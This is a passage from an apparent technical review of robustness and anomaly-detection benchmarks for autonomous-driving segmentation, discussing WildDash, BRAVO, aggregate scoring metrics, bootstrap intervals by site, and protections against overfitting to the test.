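| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Blur | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 |
| Particles in the air | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |

The impact score can never be negative, because "low" appears in both the minimum and the maximum in the formula. Chance differences therefore always look like harm. The network did better with strong blur than with none, and better with occlusion than without it, yet the formula scores both hazards as harmful.

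The tiny effect of particles is also misleading, because this group combines fog, heavy rain and light snow. Zendel and colleagues found that results varied widely within it and planned to split the group in two. Road setting mattered as well, with an mIoU of 31.3 in cities and 19.6 in tunnels.

*Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, 2022) introduced WildDash 2, a much larger successor with 5,032 images. It still puts fog, rain and snow in one group, but it adds a significance test for each hazard, the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares how the scores of affected and unaffected images rank. For a network trained on Vistas, these particles cut performance by 30.0% (p = 0.0007). After further training on WildDash 2, the loss was 14.8% (p = 0.06), just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

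The original WildDash benchmark influenced later work on robustness and anomalies. *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) used WildDash 2 to test its entry for the 2022 Robust Vision Challenge. It describes WildDash as a possible precursor of anomaly datasets because the benchmark's negative images contain things outside the usual road classes. But neither version of WildDash gives separate anomaly detection results for each hazard.

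### The BRAVO challenge

The 2024 BRAVO challenge tested robustness and anomaly detection together and attracted nearly 100 submissions. *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (2023) describes an earlier competition on the simulated MUAD data, which drew 19 entries.

Teams could train on Cityscapes alone (Track 1) or on a fixed list of seven datasets (Track 2), and the rules banned training images made by generative models. Teams submitted a class and a confidence value for each pixel of every test image. Robustness tests used ACDC, plus Cityscapes scenes with artificial drops, lens flares or replaced road surfaces. Anomaly tests used SegmentMeIfYouCan, plus Cityscapes scenes with painted-in objects.

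*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* defines the semantic score as the harmonic mean of six measures of accuracy and confidence on known classes. The anomaly score is the harmonic mean of AUROC, AP and 1 − FPR95. The BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of those two scores, so a low value in either lowers the index more than it would lower a simple average. The table shows some Track 1 results.

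| Entry | Semantic | Anomaly | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (large), simple linear output layer | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| DINOv2 (giant), Mask2Former output | 49.7 | 92.1 | 64.5 |
| PixOOD with ResNet-101 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| PhyFea | 66.3 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| RbA (baseline) | 27.7 | 59.2 | 37.7 |

Across the submissions, the semantic and anomaly scores were uncorrelated (−0.05). A team's score in real fog was strongly correlated with its score in real rain (0.92) but not with its score on SegmentMeIfYouCan (−0.03). A network's performance in bad weather therefore did not predict how well it found unknown objects, or vice versa.

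Among seven related networks, Mask2Former had the best result on SegmentMeIfYouCan (94.4) and the worst on ACDC (49.1). The low ACDC score is probably due to poor confidence values, since the network's accuracy on known classes was the highest of the seven over all the robustness tests.

The best Track 2 entry scored only 62.6, and the organisers were surprised that more training data did not help. But the winning DINOv2 team did not enter that track. Two teams entered both tracks. PixOOD's best score barely changed (61.2 and 60.8), and the other team's fell from 61.1 to 58.8.

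BRAVO comes close to testing anomaly detection in bad weather, but it does not place anomalous objects in bad-weather scenes. Its ACDC images count only towards the semantic score, and its objects are painted into fair-weather Cityscapes streets. The index therefore would not reveal a network that detects a sofa in sunshine but misses it in fog. The UNCV workshop's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) kept the same test images and added a third track for networks trained only on synthetic data.

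### Mean, worst condition and loss

Readers will want a single figure for each detector, but any such figure can mislead. The table gives invented detection rates, in percent, for three detectors at the same false alarm rate. "Loss" is the clear-weather rate minus the average of the other three rates.

| Detector | Clear | Night | Rain | Fog | Mean | Harmonic mean | Worst | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
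| A | 95 | 90 | 88 | 55 | 82 | 78 | 55 | 17 |
| B | 84 | 82 | 82 | 80 | 82 | 82 | 80 | 3 |
| C | 50 | 49 | 49 | 48 | 49 | 49 | 48 | 1 |

A and B have the same mean score, although A misses almost half of the objects in fog. Similarly, two versions of the same network on WildDash's public leaderboard have almost the same overall score, 27.8% and 27.4%, but particles in the air reduce the performance of one by 22% and the other by 42%.

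Detector C misses half of the objects in every condition, yet it ranks as the most robust of the three when judged by loss. A poor detector's score is already low and can't fall much further, as DenseHybrid's results on ComsAmy showed. Loss is useful for measuring how weather affects one detector, but not for choosing between detectors.

The worst-condition score shows A's weakness in fog but ignores its results in the other conditions. It would rank a detector that finds 56% of objects in every condition above A, which finds far more in three of the four. The harmonic mean is a compromise, but it separates A from B by only 4 points and doesn't show which condition caused the difference.

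The safest option is to publish the full table of misses and false alarms by condition, with the mean and the worst condition beside it. If a leaderboard must rank by one number, the mean over conditions is easier to interpret than a harmonic mean, provided the worst result appears in the next column.

### Intervals from whole scenes

Every figure in such a table needs an interval that accounts for the similarity of results within a site. The evaluator can compute one by resampling whole sites, a form of the bootstrap. For a condition with 20 sites, the evaluator draws 20 sites at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the detection rate on all the images from the sites drawn. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

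Suppose each of the 20 sites has five objects and the detector finds 80 of the 100 objects. Treating the objects as independent gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If the detector always finds either all five objects at a site or none, the true margin is about 18 points, and resampling by site will give roughly that figure.

When comparing conditions or detectors, the evaluator should resample whole sites, so that each draw keeps a site's clear and foggy images together, along with both detectors' results on them. The evaluator can then compute the interval for the difference, which is usually more precise than either rate alone. If only a few clear images determined the threshold, the evaluator should also resample those images and choose the threshold again in each draw.

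The method is unreliable when there are very few scenes or no failures. Eight scenes, as in RoadObstacle21, are too few for a trustworthy interval. If a detector finds every object at all 20 sites, every redrawn sample also gives 100%, so the interval has no width. An exact calculation shows that this result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14% of sites.

### Cost, noisy cells and tuning

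Labelling time is the most obvious objection to this approach, but an anomaly benchmark should need less of it per image than ACDC, which averaged 3.3 hours, or MUSES, which averaged 4.6. Those datasets label every pixel with one of 19 classes. An anomaly benchmark needs only the outlines of the object and the road and a mask of unreadable regions, and one road outline can serve all the images from a fixed camera position. The 5,650 images with objects in the example composition should therefore take less than the roughly 18,600 hours they would need at ACDC's rate.

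Software can also help find suitable images. For WildDash 2, Zendel and colleagues trained classifiers that cut the effort of searching for images about tenfold for six hazards, including overexposure and underexposure. Particles such as fog and snow were not among the six because the dataset had too few severe examples, so images of them would still have to be found by hand or staged.

The lowest score among many cells can be due to chance. Suppose a detector's true detection rate is 80% in each of 26 cells. With 250 independent objects per cell, the lowest measured rate will be about 75% on average, and with 33 per cell about 66%. A benchmark should therefore call a cell a weakness only after a second set of images from the same condition confirms the low score. Until then, the average over the worst quarter of the cells is more stable than the lowest score, although it will also be somewhat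 too low.

Detailed results also make it easier to tune a detector to the test. A team that sees 26 miss rates after every submission can adjust its detector until the weak cells improve, without making it any better on new roads. Withholding the labels helps, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the research community may still overfit to their benchmark. The organisers could publish a separate validation set with results for every cell, limit the number of submissions to the hidden test, and replace some of the test sites each year.

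Benchmarks also need to enforce fixed thresholds. If teams can download the test images and submit finished maps, they can inspect each image and choose a different threshold for it. BRAVO required teams to make their models and code accessible. An anomaly benchmark could also run the code itself, with one threshold or adaptation rule that the team registers before the test.
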